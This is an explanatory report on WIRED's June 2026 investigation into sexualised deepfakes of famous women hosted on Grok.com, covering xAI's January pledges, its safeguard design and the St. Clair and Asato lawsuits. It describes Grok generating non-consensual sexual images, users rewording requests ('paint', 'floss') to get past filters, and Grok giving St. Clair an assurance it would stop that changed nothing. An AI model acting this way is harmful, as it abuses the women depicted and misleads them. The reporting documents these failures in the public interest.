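# The June 2026 investigation into sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok

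## Grok's image tool and what xAI promised in January 2026

In June 2026 the American magazine WIRED reported that public pages on Grok.com, the website of the AI chatbot Grok, still held dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women who had not consented to them. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. Five months earlier, the companies behind Grok had promised to stop it from undressing real people. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) and, in French, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) covered the findings on 12 June.

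The companies set different rules for different versions of Grok and for different countries, so understanding what they promised, and how far they broke that promise, requires some knowledge of how the product works.

### Who owns Grok, and how people reach it

Grok answers typed requests with text, computer code or pictures. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released it in November 2023. A separate company, X Corp., owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. X.AI Holdings Corp. has owned both companies since 28 March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the direct parent of that holding company on 2 February 2026, after xAI and X Corp. had made their January promises. These dates come from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canada's private-sector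 privacy law.

xAI has since changed its name twice. In July 2026 it became SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. In October, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), Musk announced the next name, following President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The letters stand for SpaceX Super Intelligence. Under that name the company answered lawsuits by two American states in November, which AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) describes.

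People can use Grok in three ways. The @Grok account on X, which xAI operates, replies in a thread when someone tags it with a request. Grok on X is a chatbot inside the social network, provided by X Corp. Standalone Grok, which xAI runs, is a separate app and website (Grok.com) with some settings that the other two lack.

When @Grok replies in a public thread, the picture is public by default. Pictures from Grok on X and Standalone Grok stay private unless the user shares a public link, which lets anyone who has it see the picture. In *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, an expert comment for the University of Oxford, Fedorczyk attributed much of the harm to @Grok's public replies, because a single request both makes the image and spreads it to a potentially vast audience.

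Outsiders can also count the images posted in public replies. One estimate put @Grok and its sister products at about three million sexualised images in eleven days around the turn of the year. Outsiders can't make the same count for standalone Grok, and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful deepfakes made there. WIRED's June findings concern this more private part of the product and cover only pictures whose makers had shared a link.

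### From borrowed model to "Edit Image" button

Grok gained the ability to make pictures in August 2024. The feature was then available only in Grok on X and ran on Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs. Fortune (2024) described users having "a ball" with it, and the early results included a sexualised picture of Kamala Harris as a dominatrix standing over Joe Biden.

In December 2024 xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora, and also offered it in Standalone Grok. In March 2025 the @Grok account became able to generate images from text requests, and about a month later it could also edit them. Editing extended the risk to people who are not famous, because an edit can start from a photograph of anybody. A text request produces likenesses only of people whose faces the model can already draw, who in practice are mostly famous.

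Grok Imagine, the model and tool at the centre of the later trouble, followed in July 2025 on all three routes. The Privacy Commissioner singles out one improvement, which is that it kept a person's face closer to the original photograph. MediaPost's *xAI Invites Grok Users To Create Not-Safe-For-Work Videos In Seconds* reported that paying subscribers on iOS could also make 15-second videos, with a "spicy mode" for sexual content that included partial female nudity. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported alarm over the launch in early August. According to Fedorczyk, the video generator was already producing sexual deepfakes of celebrities at its launch, and several warnings went unheeded.

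Finally, on 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across X, including those posted by other people. Clicking it took the user to Grok.com, where the editing took place in Standalone Grok, and the user could then download the result or post it on X. A rule that covered only the @Grok account would therefore not apply to pictures edited through the button.

Within days, many users were asking @Grok to strip women in photographs down to bikinis or less. Using AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed or nearly undressed is called nudification. xAI and X Corp. say they began investigating on 28 December. Fortune (2026) reported that a request to put a woman "in a transparent bikini" still worked on 6 January.

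### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard is any measure against forbidden output, and a company can add one at several points. It can restrict who uses the tool, for instance by limiting it to paying users. It can also filter requests, checking the user's words and any accompanying photograph before the model generates an image. Such filters are cheap to run but easy to get around by rewording the request. Some of xAI's filters looked for key words such as "child", but in December users got explicit pictures from @Grok with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

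A filter on the result checks the finished picture, so clever wording no longer helps the user directly. The difficulty is then recognising what the picture shows. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), companies have lists of digital fingerprints of known images, and a program can compare each new file with the list. A newly generated picture usually won't be on any such list, so another program has to judge it by its content.

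A company can check a picture again when the user asks for a public link, and refuse to create one. After that, it has to rely on searching its own servers for pictures its checks missed, acting on complaints and deleting what it finds. Better filters on new requests don't affect a picture that already has an address on Grok.com. It stays there until someone removes it or disables the link.

For the June investigation, a forbidden picture on a public page proves a failure of hosting. It also proves that the newer filters failed, but only if someone made the picture after xAI installed them. IBTimes UK noted that Grok.com does not show when a picture was made.

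### The promises of January 2026

Musk first responded to the complaints with humorous emojis. On 3 January he wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X repeated the warning the next day and added that it would remove unlawful material and permanently suspend offenders. In these messages, Musk and X put the responsibility on users and did not promise to change the tool.

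According to xAI, the first change came on 8 January, when it limited image generation through @Grok to subscribers to X's paid tier. X argued that this helped hold abusers to account. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* quotes the British prime minister's office, which replied that X had merely turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

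The January pledge proper came late on Wednesday 14 January, in a post by X's safety team. According to DW (2026), X said it had put technical measures in place against "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" through the Grok account. It also announced a block by location. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the rule: no user could any longer generate "images of real people in bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" in places "where it's illegal". Together with the limit to paying users, which X restated in the same post, the new restrictions were these:

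| Restriction | Route | Users | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only paying subscribers may generate or edit images | @Grok | Free users lose access | No limit by country |
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing | @Grok | Everyone, paying subscribers included | No limit by country |
| No generating of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar | @Grok and Grok on X | Everyone | Only where such images are illegal |

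Standalone Grok is missing from the table because X's announcement applied none of the three restrictions to it. Gizmodo found that image generation remained free there and in the Grok tab on X. NCOSE's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* objected that the location-based block covered only X and not the separate app. xAI later told the Canadian regulator that a block on sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people had reached Standalone Grok on the same day, 14 January, but the public post did not mention this. In June, WIRED looked at Grok.com, the version of the product about which X had promised least.

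The wording is loose in other ways. "Editing of images of real people in revealing clothing" could literally mean editing photographs in which someone already wears a bikini. Reporters took it to mean edits that put people into one, the only reading that addresses the complaints of the previous weeks. The specific restrictions also refer only to clothing and images, and do not mention sexual acts, full nudity or video, all of which appeared in June.

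TechTRP's *X Announces Safety Updates, Geoblock Restricts Users From Generating Images Of People* (2026) reports the general part of X's statement. X claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. It said it removed "high-priority" material, acted against accounts that broke its rules and reported people who sought child abuse material to the police. It added that its staff were working around the clock on further safeguards. It also said its rules had not changed and applied however a user had made the content. These are the rules of X, the social network, and they do not obviously cover a picture that never leaves Grok.com.

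X never said which countries its block by location would apply to, as Reuters pointed out in *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk's climbdown*, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had kept that part of the promise. The list would in any case have depended on the law. Britain was only then bringing into force an offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes without consent. In the United States, NCOSE conceded, some bikini pictures might not be explicit enough to fall under the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. And because the block depends on the requester's location, a user in a permissive country could still make a picture of a woman in a strict one, and people in the strict country could see it.

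On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the ban on undressing people did not yet work. Virginia's attorney general argues in one of the November lawsuits that X's January statements about these changes were "false, deceptive or misleading".

### Imaginary adults and real ones

xAI never promised to keep Grok free of sexual content. Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", in line with what R-rated films show (in American cinemas, people under 17 need an adult with them to see these). "Imaginary" already implies that real people are off limits. RobotDyn's *Elon Musk and Grok’s Daring Adventure in AI Censorship*, a weak source but the more explicit one on this point, reports that Musk expressly excluded them. Under xAI's terms of service Grok may generate "sexual situations", though users may not employ it for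 harm or abuse.

This policy makes the safeguards' task much harder. A company that forbids all sexual images only needs software that can recognise them. Virginia's attorney general argues that most large AI developers took roughly this approach. xAI's software must also decide whether the person shown is an adult and whether they exist. A photorealistic image alone doesn't show whether its subject is invented or a real person, such as a particular actress.

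The system has to look for other clues that a person is real, such as a name in the request or an uploaded photograph. The photograph may itself be synthetic, so a cautious system would have to treat every uploaded face as real. If a user provides neither and describes a well-known woman by her hair, her films and her most famous dress, the only clue is the likeness in the finished picture. To catch that, xAI would have to compare the result with pictures of real people. It could plausibly do this for celebrities and politicians, whose photographs are widely available, but covering everyone else would require an enormous collection of private faces, which would create another privacy problem.

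Famous women should therefore be the easier case for Grok's filters, at least in realistic pictures. Some of the June material was animated or plainly artificial in style, which makes it even harder to tell a real woman from an imaginary one, because a drawing can depict a real congresswoman without looking like a photograph of her.

Even a perfect detector of real people would not show whether the person had consented. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) covers nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, real or generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. xAI's acceptable use policy forbids "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner". However, the Privacy Commissioner observed that the companies' terms did not seem to rule out sexual deepfakes of people who consent to them. Both companies acknowledged that they had no process for checking whether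 anyone had consented.

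## The June 2026 investigation: how the images were found and how xAI responded

WIRED carried out the investigation, and IBTimes UK, Clubic and other outlets reported its findings. Within about a day of those two outlets' reports, Salvatico (2026) covered the story for Brazilian readers in *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos*, Antipov (2026) covered it for Russian readers in *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine*, and InternetUA (2026) covered it in Ukrainian in *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI*. All of them credit WIRED, so their agreement on a point doesn't make it more certain. InternetUA is a step further removed from WIRED than the rest because it took its text from another Ukrainian site.

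### Hundreds of links, dozens of them sexualised

WIRED's reporters went through hundreds of public links to images and videos made with Grok Imagine. Dozens led to sexualised material. Users had also posted some of the links on X, in some cases only days before WIRED's article came out.

WIRED's description of this result, quoted by the trade site Social Media Today, is less specific than most retellings. WIRED wrote that the dozens of links led to sexualised images and videos, "including those created without the subject's consent", but gave no figure in that sentence for the non-consensual ones. IBTimes UK adds that WIRED found fully explicit videos of women who appeared to be invented. If the dozens include those videos, fewer links showed real women than the headlines suggest. There may well have been dozens of deepfakes of real women too, but the quoted sentence does not establish that.

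Images on Grok.com are much easier to trace to Grok than images collected from social media. A sexual deepfake on X could come from any of several generators, and a company can deny that its tool made it. A public link on Grok.com leads to a page where xAI itself stores and displays what someone generated with Grok. The reporters also didn't need to create any new deepfakes to find out that the site held them.

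The reporters gave up control over the sample. Neither IBTimes UK nor Social Media Today explains how the reporters gathered the addresses. They might have searched X for links to Grok.com, followed forums where people trade those links, or used a search engine, and each method would produce a different mix of images. A deepfake forum would yield almost entirely sexual material, while a general search might turn up mostly pictures of things like cats and landscapes.

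For that reason, nobody can turn the finding into a rate. "Dozens" out of "hundreds" could mean from about one link in forty (24 of 999) to about one in two (99 of 200). Even the exact fraction would describe only the links these reporters happened to collect. Measuring how much of Grok's output consists of sexual deepfakes would require a random sample of everything people generate, including what they never share, and only xAI could draw one.

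IBTimes UK suggests that the findings are probably just a glimpse of what users make in private. This is almost certainly true of the quantity, since the pages WIRED found are a minimum. The share of private output that is sexual is harder to guess. It would be higher than the public share if people hide their most explicit creations, but lower if they create links mainly for pictures they expect to attract attention.

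### What the pages showed

The women included celebrities and one politician, the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Most retellings do not name the celebrities. IBTimes UK also describes a Grok Imagine video, shared on X, that made Ashley St. Clair appear to dance in a bikini. St. Clair has a child with Musk and had been suing xAI since January over earlier deepfakes.

Some of the material showed full nudity or sexual acts. Other videos showed partly clothed women as captives of a giant man. "Sexualised" here covers material ranging from a dance in a bikini to pornography, and the outlets give no breakdown by type.

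Some of the pictures were animated or plainly artificial, and others were photorealistic. Antipov points out that the photorealistic ones are particularly dangerous because a viewer may believe the woman took part in a real scene. A cartoon carries little of that risk, and for the same reason it hardly counts as a deepfake in the strict sense. It can still be NCII, and it can humiliate a woman whether or not anyone believes it.

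WIRED could hardly have checked with every woman that she had not consented to the images. Spokespeople for Ocasio-Cortez did not immediately respond to its request for comment. But it is safe to infer that a sitting member of Congress and a woman already in court over such images did not consent, and nearly as safe to infer the same about the celebrities.

Antipov reports that lawyers and specialists in digital abuse worry especially about combining an image generator with a social network. Making and spreading such pictures used to take separate tools, separate websites and some skill. The links on X show that the combination still worked in June, though it took more steps than a public request to @Grok. The user had to generate the picture, create a link and post it. These steps are a small obstacle, but they give xAI one more chance to check the picture, and X another when the link is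 posted.

### How the story grew

Several outlets went further than the sentence from WIRED that Social Media Today quotes:

| Outlet | How it put the finding | Where it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Clubic | Dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American were still online this week | Counts all the dozens as pictures of well-known women who had not consented |
| Salvatico | Dozens of items simulated the nudity of celebrities and a congresswoman | Makes nudity the common feature, although IBTimes UK describes partly clothed women as well |
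| Antipov | Journalists found dozens of new violations in just a couple of days | Calls the material new, although the pages carry no dates |
| InternetUA | Grok continues to generate dozens of sexualised images and videos | Treats stored pictures as fresh output |
| Social Media Today | Grok "is still generating deepfake nudes" | Treats stored pictures as fresh output, just above the quoted sentence about hosted links |

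Some of these may be fair summaries of other passages in WIRED's article, but they overstate what a collection of links can establish. Antipov's headline goes furthest, adding that xAI didn't even try to stop the deepfakes, although the article beneath it reports that the restrictions had become tougher since January. Antipov and InternetUA also describe the findings of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada as preliminary, but the Commissioner had issued the final report on 11 June, after sending the companies preliminary findings.

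Figures from January cause more serious confusion. IBTimes UK's article on the June findings also mentions three million images, an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit. Social Media Today gives a rate of 190 images a minute, which is the same three million spread over eleven days. Neither outlet attributes the figure to WIRED, but anyone skimming the articles could easily conclude that the magazine had found millions of deepfakes on Grok.com.

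The January figures describe a different set of images from those WIRED found. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported in The New York Times on 22 January that Grok had made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. They relied on separate estimates by the newspaper and the Center, both based on data from X. The images came from a surge of requests to Grok's account on X that began in late December. WIRED's reporters looked at hundreds of links on a different website five months later. The January totals are tens of thousands of times larger than any figure WIRED reported.

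### The same requests on other systems

WIRED also tried some of the requests on other companies' systems. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude all refused them as inappropriate. Google's Gemini refused one but answered another with an image of a celebrity in a giant's hand. Google declined to comment.

The choice of requests biases this comparison against Grok. According to Antipov, the requests had already worked in Grok Imagine, so Grok had failed on every one before the test began. If WIRED had instead collected requests that got past ChatGPT, Grok might have refused some of them. The number of requests may also have been small. IBTimes UK gives no total, and its account of Gemini implies only that there were at least two. The test can't rank the systems or show how often any of them fails.

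Three other systems refused wordings that Grok had accepted, so software available in June could recognise those requests as unacceptable. This weakens one defence of xAI. Social Media Today argues that no company can fully prevent misuse of an image generator, because users can phrase the same request in endless ways. Clubic adds that guides to getting round Grok's restrictions circulate openly, so a wording that works for one person can soon work for many. It is therefore unreasonable to expect xAI to block every such request, but Social Media Today itself concedes that the company could apparently be doing more.

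It is less clear how much of the difference comes from better detection. OpenAI and Google keep their systems away from explicit material in general, so ChatGPT may have refused these requests without recognising that they concerned a real person. A tester could check by giving each system the same scene twice, once with a celebrity's name and once with an invented character. If a system refused both, its broad ban on sexual content would explain the result. If it refused only the scene with the celebrity, it would be doing what xAI's policy requires of Grok. Neither IBTimes UK nor Antipov mentions such a test.

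Gemini's mixed result shows that Grok's competitors have not all solved the problem. Testing Gemini also had a drawback. It created a new image of a real woman, which the reporters had avoided doing while they only looked at pages that others had made.

IBTimes UK quotes Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit deepfakes for nearly a decade, as saying that Grok and X may have made changes since January but "still have not done a sufficient job" of reaching the standard of other mainstream tools. This seems a fair reading of limited evidence. The standard is also modest, since xAI would only have to match what its competitors already do.

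### After WIRED asked for comment

WIRED contacted xAI and X about the material on Grok.com. Neither answered, according to IBTimes UK. Shortly afterwards the material began to disappear.

The outlets differ on how much of the material disappeared. IBTimes UK writes that the images and videos disappeared from Grok.com, suggesting that xAI removed everything the reporters had asked about. Antipov writes that some of the pages stopped opening, and InternetUA that part of the material became unavailable. Both versions could be true if WIRED sent xAI only some of the addresses. Or xAI may have left up the videos of invented women, which its terms may allow. Knowingly leaving deepfakes of real women online would be much more serious, but none of the three outlets identifies the pages that stayed online.

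X also took down the post with the video of St. Clair and posts containing the links, saying that they had broken the platform's rules. The companies would therefore find it hard to argue that these posts fell within the adult content that Grok permits. IBTimes UK and Antipov report no such explanation for the pages on Grok.com.

The silence in June contrasts with the response to a similar NBC report in April, when X's safety team said it prohibits users from making "nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and from undressing real people with its tools. That response does not address how often the software lets users do so anyway, or how X would find out.

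The earlier safeguards had failed, or had come too late for pictures already on the site. Pages went offline in June only after reporters found them and told xAI. The company could evidently disable a page quickly once it was told about it, so its problem was in finding the pages, or in looking for them.

xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it had begun "further proactive checks" of social media sites to detect and remove material that might break its rules, and X Corp. described similar checks on X. Grok.com links in posts on X are about the easiest material for such checks to find, since one corporate group runs both sites and can see both the post and the page it links to. WIRED's reporters still found some there. The checks may have caught many others, but outsiders can't tell because reporters can't count posts that X deleted before they could see them.

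xAI also had better means of searching than the reporters did. They could open a page only if they had its address, whereas xAI runs the servers and receives the words of every request. The companies' own account of their clean-up in the winter mentions reviewing requests as well as pictures. Looking for the names of a few thousand actresses, singers and politicians among the requests behind public links would miss anyone whom a user had described without naming, but it would be a cheap place to start.

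Even if a page is removed quickly, anyone who opened it could already have saved a copy, and deleting the pages WIRED found doesn't remove any it missed. A woman can't complain about a page on Grok.com until somebody shows her the link, so complaint and removal work best for pictures that have already spread widely enough for someone to notice them.

The removals also prevent anyone outside xAI from checking what the pages showed or looking for clues to their age, though this was presumably unintended.

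### Before or after the pledge?

How much the June findings count against the January pledge depends on when people made the pictures. That could have been in the five or six months between Grok Imagine's launch and the pledge, or in the five months after it.

The recent posts on X don't establish when the pictures were made, because a link posted in June could lead to a picture made earlier. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said it appeared that explicit content was "still being hosted on Grok and shared on X". That would be true even if every picture dated from the previous autumn.

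Still, some of the material was probably new. People tend to share pictures soon after making them, and the open circulation of guides to evading the filters suggests that users were still trying to get around them. In early February, after the pledge, Reuters reported that Grok could still produce deepfake nudes, according to Social Media Today. This evidence does not establish the date of any page WIRED found, but it would be odd if all of them showed pictures at least five months old.

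WIRED would have had much stronger evidence if it had given Grok the same requests in June and received the same kind of pictures, because nobody could then have attributed them to old material. IBTimes UK mentions safety tests that showed a contrast between Grok and its rivals, but it describes results only for the other systems. The reporters might have tested Grok again, though Antipov's account suggests that they compared those results with images Grok users had already made.

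xAI could probably resolve the question in an afternoon. IBTimes UK describes the platform as concealing timestamps, which implies that the company has them. It could publish the creation dates of the pages it took down without naming a single woman or user. If all of them fell before 14 January, the findings would no longer count against the new filters.

Pictures from before the pledge would still count against the company. xAI and X told the Privacy Commissioner that they had begun "sweeps" for forbidden content on 28 December and had carried out more in early January. Those sweeps would have missed most of these pictures, which would then have stayed online for five more months while xAI faced lawsuits and answered regulators about this kind of material. A sexualised video of a serving congresswoman should have been easy to notice.

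### Undressing real people had become harder

According to IBTimes UK, the researchers whom WIRED consulted said the filters xAI had introduced since January appeared to have reduced the use of Grok to undress real people. Fewer such images were appearing on X, and users on Reddit and AI deepfake forums were complaining that moderation had become stricter.

The forum complaints are credible evidence that the filters block some requests, because they come from people who keep trying to make this material and have no reason to flatter xAI. They can't be used to estimate what proportion is blocked, because users who succeed may not post about it.

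The decline on X has several possible causes, including better filters. xAI also told the Privacy Commissioner that it had barred non-paying users from generating images and videos in the Imagine tab of Standalone Grok and had limited how much they could generate in its chat tab. Those restrictions could have reduced abuse even if the filters had not improved. Some users may have grown bored with a fad, and others may have moved to places researchers can't see, including the private side of Grok.com. The retellings give no figures for the decline, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

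WIRED's findings are compatible with progress against undressing, because much of the June material instead involved sexual acts, captivity scenes and animation. xAI told the Commissioner that it had become better at identifying and rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing, and the researchers saw that kind of abuse decline. Social Media Today's conclusion that xAI seems simply to have restricted access overlooks this work. Antipov comes closer, judging that the restrictions had reduced the scale of the problem but that people could still make and host such pictures. xAI also told the Commissioner that it was still developing and testing a more sophisticated system that would consider the context of a request, which might catch more of the other scenes.

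## The women depicted and the law they can use

Reports of WIRED's June findings named Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, and Ashley St. Clair, a conservative American writer who has a son with Elon Musk. Leaving the other celebrities unnamed makes the findings harder to check, but naming them would have sent more people looking for the pictures.

Before June, Ocasio-Cortez was already sponsoring a bill about sexual deepfakes, and St. Clair was suing xAI over them. The British MP Jess Asato also sued the company on 3 June, nine days before the findings spread. She isn't one of the women named in June, but Grok users had made similar pictures of her in January. She relies on data protection law, which covers some pictures that American deepfake law does not.

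### Why public figures are targets

An image generator can draw a famous man or woman from a written request alone, and pictures of either attract a large audience. But a 2023 survey cited in Baldocchi's law-review note *Defective by Design* found that 99% of the people targeted in deepfake pornography were women.

Advocates interviewed in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* attribute the difference to power. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford, says that, unlike people who use a nudification app for their own gratification, people who post such pictures publicly want to harass women and drive them out of positions of authority. With the @Grok account, a harasser could also be sure the woman would see the picture, because it appeared in the replies to her own post.

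Omny Miranda Martone, who founded the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, says people use sexualised deepfakes to silence women in politics, particularly women of colour, and cites Ocasio-Cortez as a repeated target. While Martone was campaigning for a bill against deepfakes, attackers also made deepfakes of Martone and sent them to Martone's organisation to try to get them fired.

The timing of other cases fits this account. St. Clair told Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*, that the more she spoke out about the pictures, the more of them people made. Pictures of Asato appeared after she criticised Grok. But retaliation explains pictures in a woman's replies better than it explains the pages WIRED found, since nobody notifies a woman when a user creates a public link on Grok.com. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, says men share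 the pictures, and the tricks for making them, to impress each other, which may explain those pages better.

It is harder to establish how often such pictures drive women out of public life. Ocasio-Cortez, St. Clair and Asato all kept speaking, but they had large audiences and the means to fight back. A woman who closed her account or decided not to run for office would not appear in a lawsuit. Martone says that people who aren't celebrities or advocates rarely get a response when they report pictures to X.

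### St. Clair's suit against xAI

St. Clair was 27 when she sued, and had about a million followers on X. She announced early in 2025 that Musk was the father of her son, and the two have since fought over custody. According to Nolan, commenters on X regularly dismiss her as a vindictive former girlfriend who wants Musk's money. Her legal claims do not depend on her relationship with him.

According to St. Clair's complaint, as Truthdig describes it, on 4 January she found a picture in which Grok had put her in a black bikini at a user's request. She asked Grok to take it down and make no more, and Grok generated a reply agreeing. More pictures followed, some showing her in sexual poses. Others altered a photograph of her at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini. Another put St. Clair, who is Jewish, in a bikini covered with swastikas.

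Grok's agreement to stop probably did not change what it would do for the next user, because a chatbot can produce such a promise without anyone at the company changing a filter. She says in Newsday that X first told her the pictures broke none of its rules, and later promised not to allow images of her to be used or altered without her consent. She alleges that X then retaliated by removing her verification mark and her ability to earn money from her account.

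Reports differ by a day on when she sued. Delouya and Gold, in *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, report that she sued on a Wednesday, which would be 14 January, the day of the January pledge. Her law firm, C.A. Goldberg, gives 15 January, which is the safer date. She filed in a New York state court and asked for damages and an immediate order barring xAI from allowing more deepfakes of her.

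#### Treating Grok as a defective product

Her lawyers argue that Grok is a defective product. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists claims of defective design, manufacture and marketing, along with negligence and unjust enrichment. Her lawyer Carrie Goldberg also calls xAI a public nuisance.

This approach is meant to get round Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a man uploads a fake nude to a social network, the woman depicted can usually sue only him. St. Clair argues that xAI made the pictures itself, with a tool it could have built differently. xAI can answer that users chose the woman and typed the request. Baldocchi writes that companies offering generative AI receive Section 230 protection, while Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate told Nolan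 that AI platforms lack the protection social media companies have. St. Clair's case could help settle who is right.

Baldocchi explains that a woman who gets past Section 230 has to show that xAI sold a product whose design was not reasonably safe and that the design was a substantial factor in her injury. A jury would then weigh the product's usefulness against its dangers. Grok as a whole is useful to many people, but its ability to undress real women without their consent has almost no legitimate use, and xAI's decision to restrict it in January suggests that the company could remove it without ruining the rest. xAI can reply that no filter catches every wording, so some abuse will survive any design.

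#### The fight over Texas

When the Associated Press asked about the allegations, xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies". On the day she sued, xAI moved her case to federal court in Manhattan and filed its own suit against her in northern Texas, arguing that she had broken her user agreement by suing anywhere else. Delouya and Gold say xAI asked for $75,000, while Newsday says the sum was undisclosed. Both could be right if xAI asked for "more than $75,000", the minimum for a federal court to hear most disputes between citizens of different states.

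Nolan notes that X's terms send federal lawsuits to the Northern District of Texas, although X has its headquarters in the Western District. Republican presidents appointed ten of the Northern District's eleven active judges, and the court assigns cases by the division where they are filed, so a party can influence which judge it gets. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) and Nolan's article together show that the Texas suit went to Reed O'Connor, who has owned Tesla stock. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, calls the choice of court "a form of judge shopping".

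St. Clair replied that the terms govern her own use of X and have nothing to do with pictures other people made of her. This is intuitively appealing, but it did not persuade the New York court:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | The New York judge refused her an emergency order against further pictures, but told xAI to explain why he should not grant one |
| April | She asked the Texas court to dismiss xAI's suit, calling it "jurisdictional bullying" |
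| 23 June | The New York court enforced the clause that sends disputes to Texas |
| July | The judge refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to step in |
| August | xAI asked the Texas court to keep its own suit against her alive |

Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026) covers the January ruling, and its *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) covers the July ruling. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* covers the August filing. Neither ruling addressed whether Grok is a defective product. As of August, the claims brought by the mother of Musk's child were bound for Texas, where X.AI was also suing her.

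The June decision relied partly on St. Clair's admission, reported in PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*, that she had seen the terms. In August, in a case about the privacy of people's questions to Grok, a California judge declined to send the suit to Texas because xAI had displayed its terms too faintly for the user to notice them. In September another federal judge in California refused to pause or move a proposed class action over Grok deepfakes, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI had argued that three of the four plaintiffs, all X users, had clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms. The fourth was not described as an X user.

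A famous woman who has never opened an account with X or xAI should therefore be in a better position than St. Clair, at least on where she can sue, because she hasn't agreed to their terms.

WIRED found the Grok Imagine video of St. Clair on X five months after she had unsuccessfully asked a judge for an emergency order to stop such material.

### Asato's claim in London

Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, had campaigned for a year and a half for a ban on nudification apps. In January she condemned Grok's part in the wave of sexualised pictures, and users responded by making pictures of her. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) describes pictures of her in a bikini with exaggerated breasts, with a swastika or a hammer and sickle, and pregnant with quintuplets in a kitchen. The worst was a video in which men surrounded her, drugged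 her with chloroform and lifted her skirt. It contained no nudity but implied a sexual assault.

Asato and others reported the material to X, which repeatedly rejected their complaints. According to Asato, X removed the video, which depicted her being prepared for rape, only after a lawyer wrote to the company. Someone without an MP's staff and access to the press could expect to have a harder time.

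Asato filed her suit at the High Court on 3 June, according to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), published the next day. Several outlets covered the same suit as news in late July, which has caused some confusion about its date. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) explains that Asato lodged the claim in June and asked for a specific court order in July.

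#### Privacy and personal data

Asato makes two kinds of claim, one of them for misuse of private information. English judges developed this wrong to protect people against intrusions such as the publication of medical details. A court asks whether the person could reasonably expect privacy, then weighs that against other people's freedom of expression. A fake picture fits this test a little awkwardly, since it reveals no true fact about her body. Asato argues that the experience is close to a real intrusion. In remarks carried by ABC News, she said that nobody could strip her in the street and put her in a bikini, and that she doesn't see why anyone should be able to do it online.

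The data protection claim relies on the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, which regulate what organisations do with information about identifiable people. A photograph of Asato is personal data, and her side can argue that a new picture Grok makes of her is too. The claim doesn't depend on how much skin the picture shows, which is a great advantage because much of the material contained no nudity and many laws on intimate images wouldn't cover it. Asato told WIRED that the issue is "the lack of consent", according to Tech Times UK.

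These duties mostly fall on whoever decides why and how to use the data. xAI could say that the user who asked for the picture made those decisions. Asato's lawyers point instead to the company's design choices. They allege that Grok sometimes added sexual details no user had requested, which would make it difficult to blame the user for those details. They also cite Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any conversation begins. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), the lawyers quote it as setting "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and telling Grok to "assume good intent".

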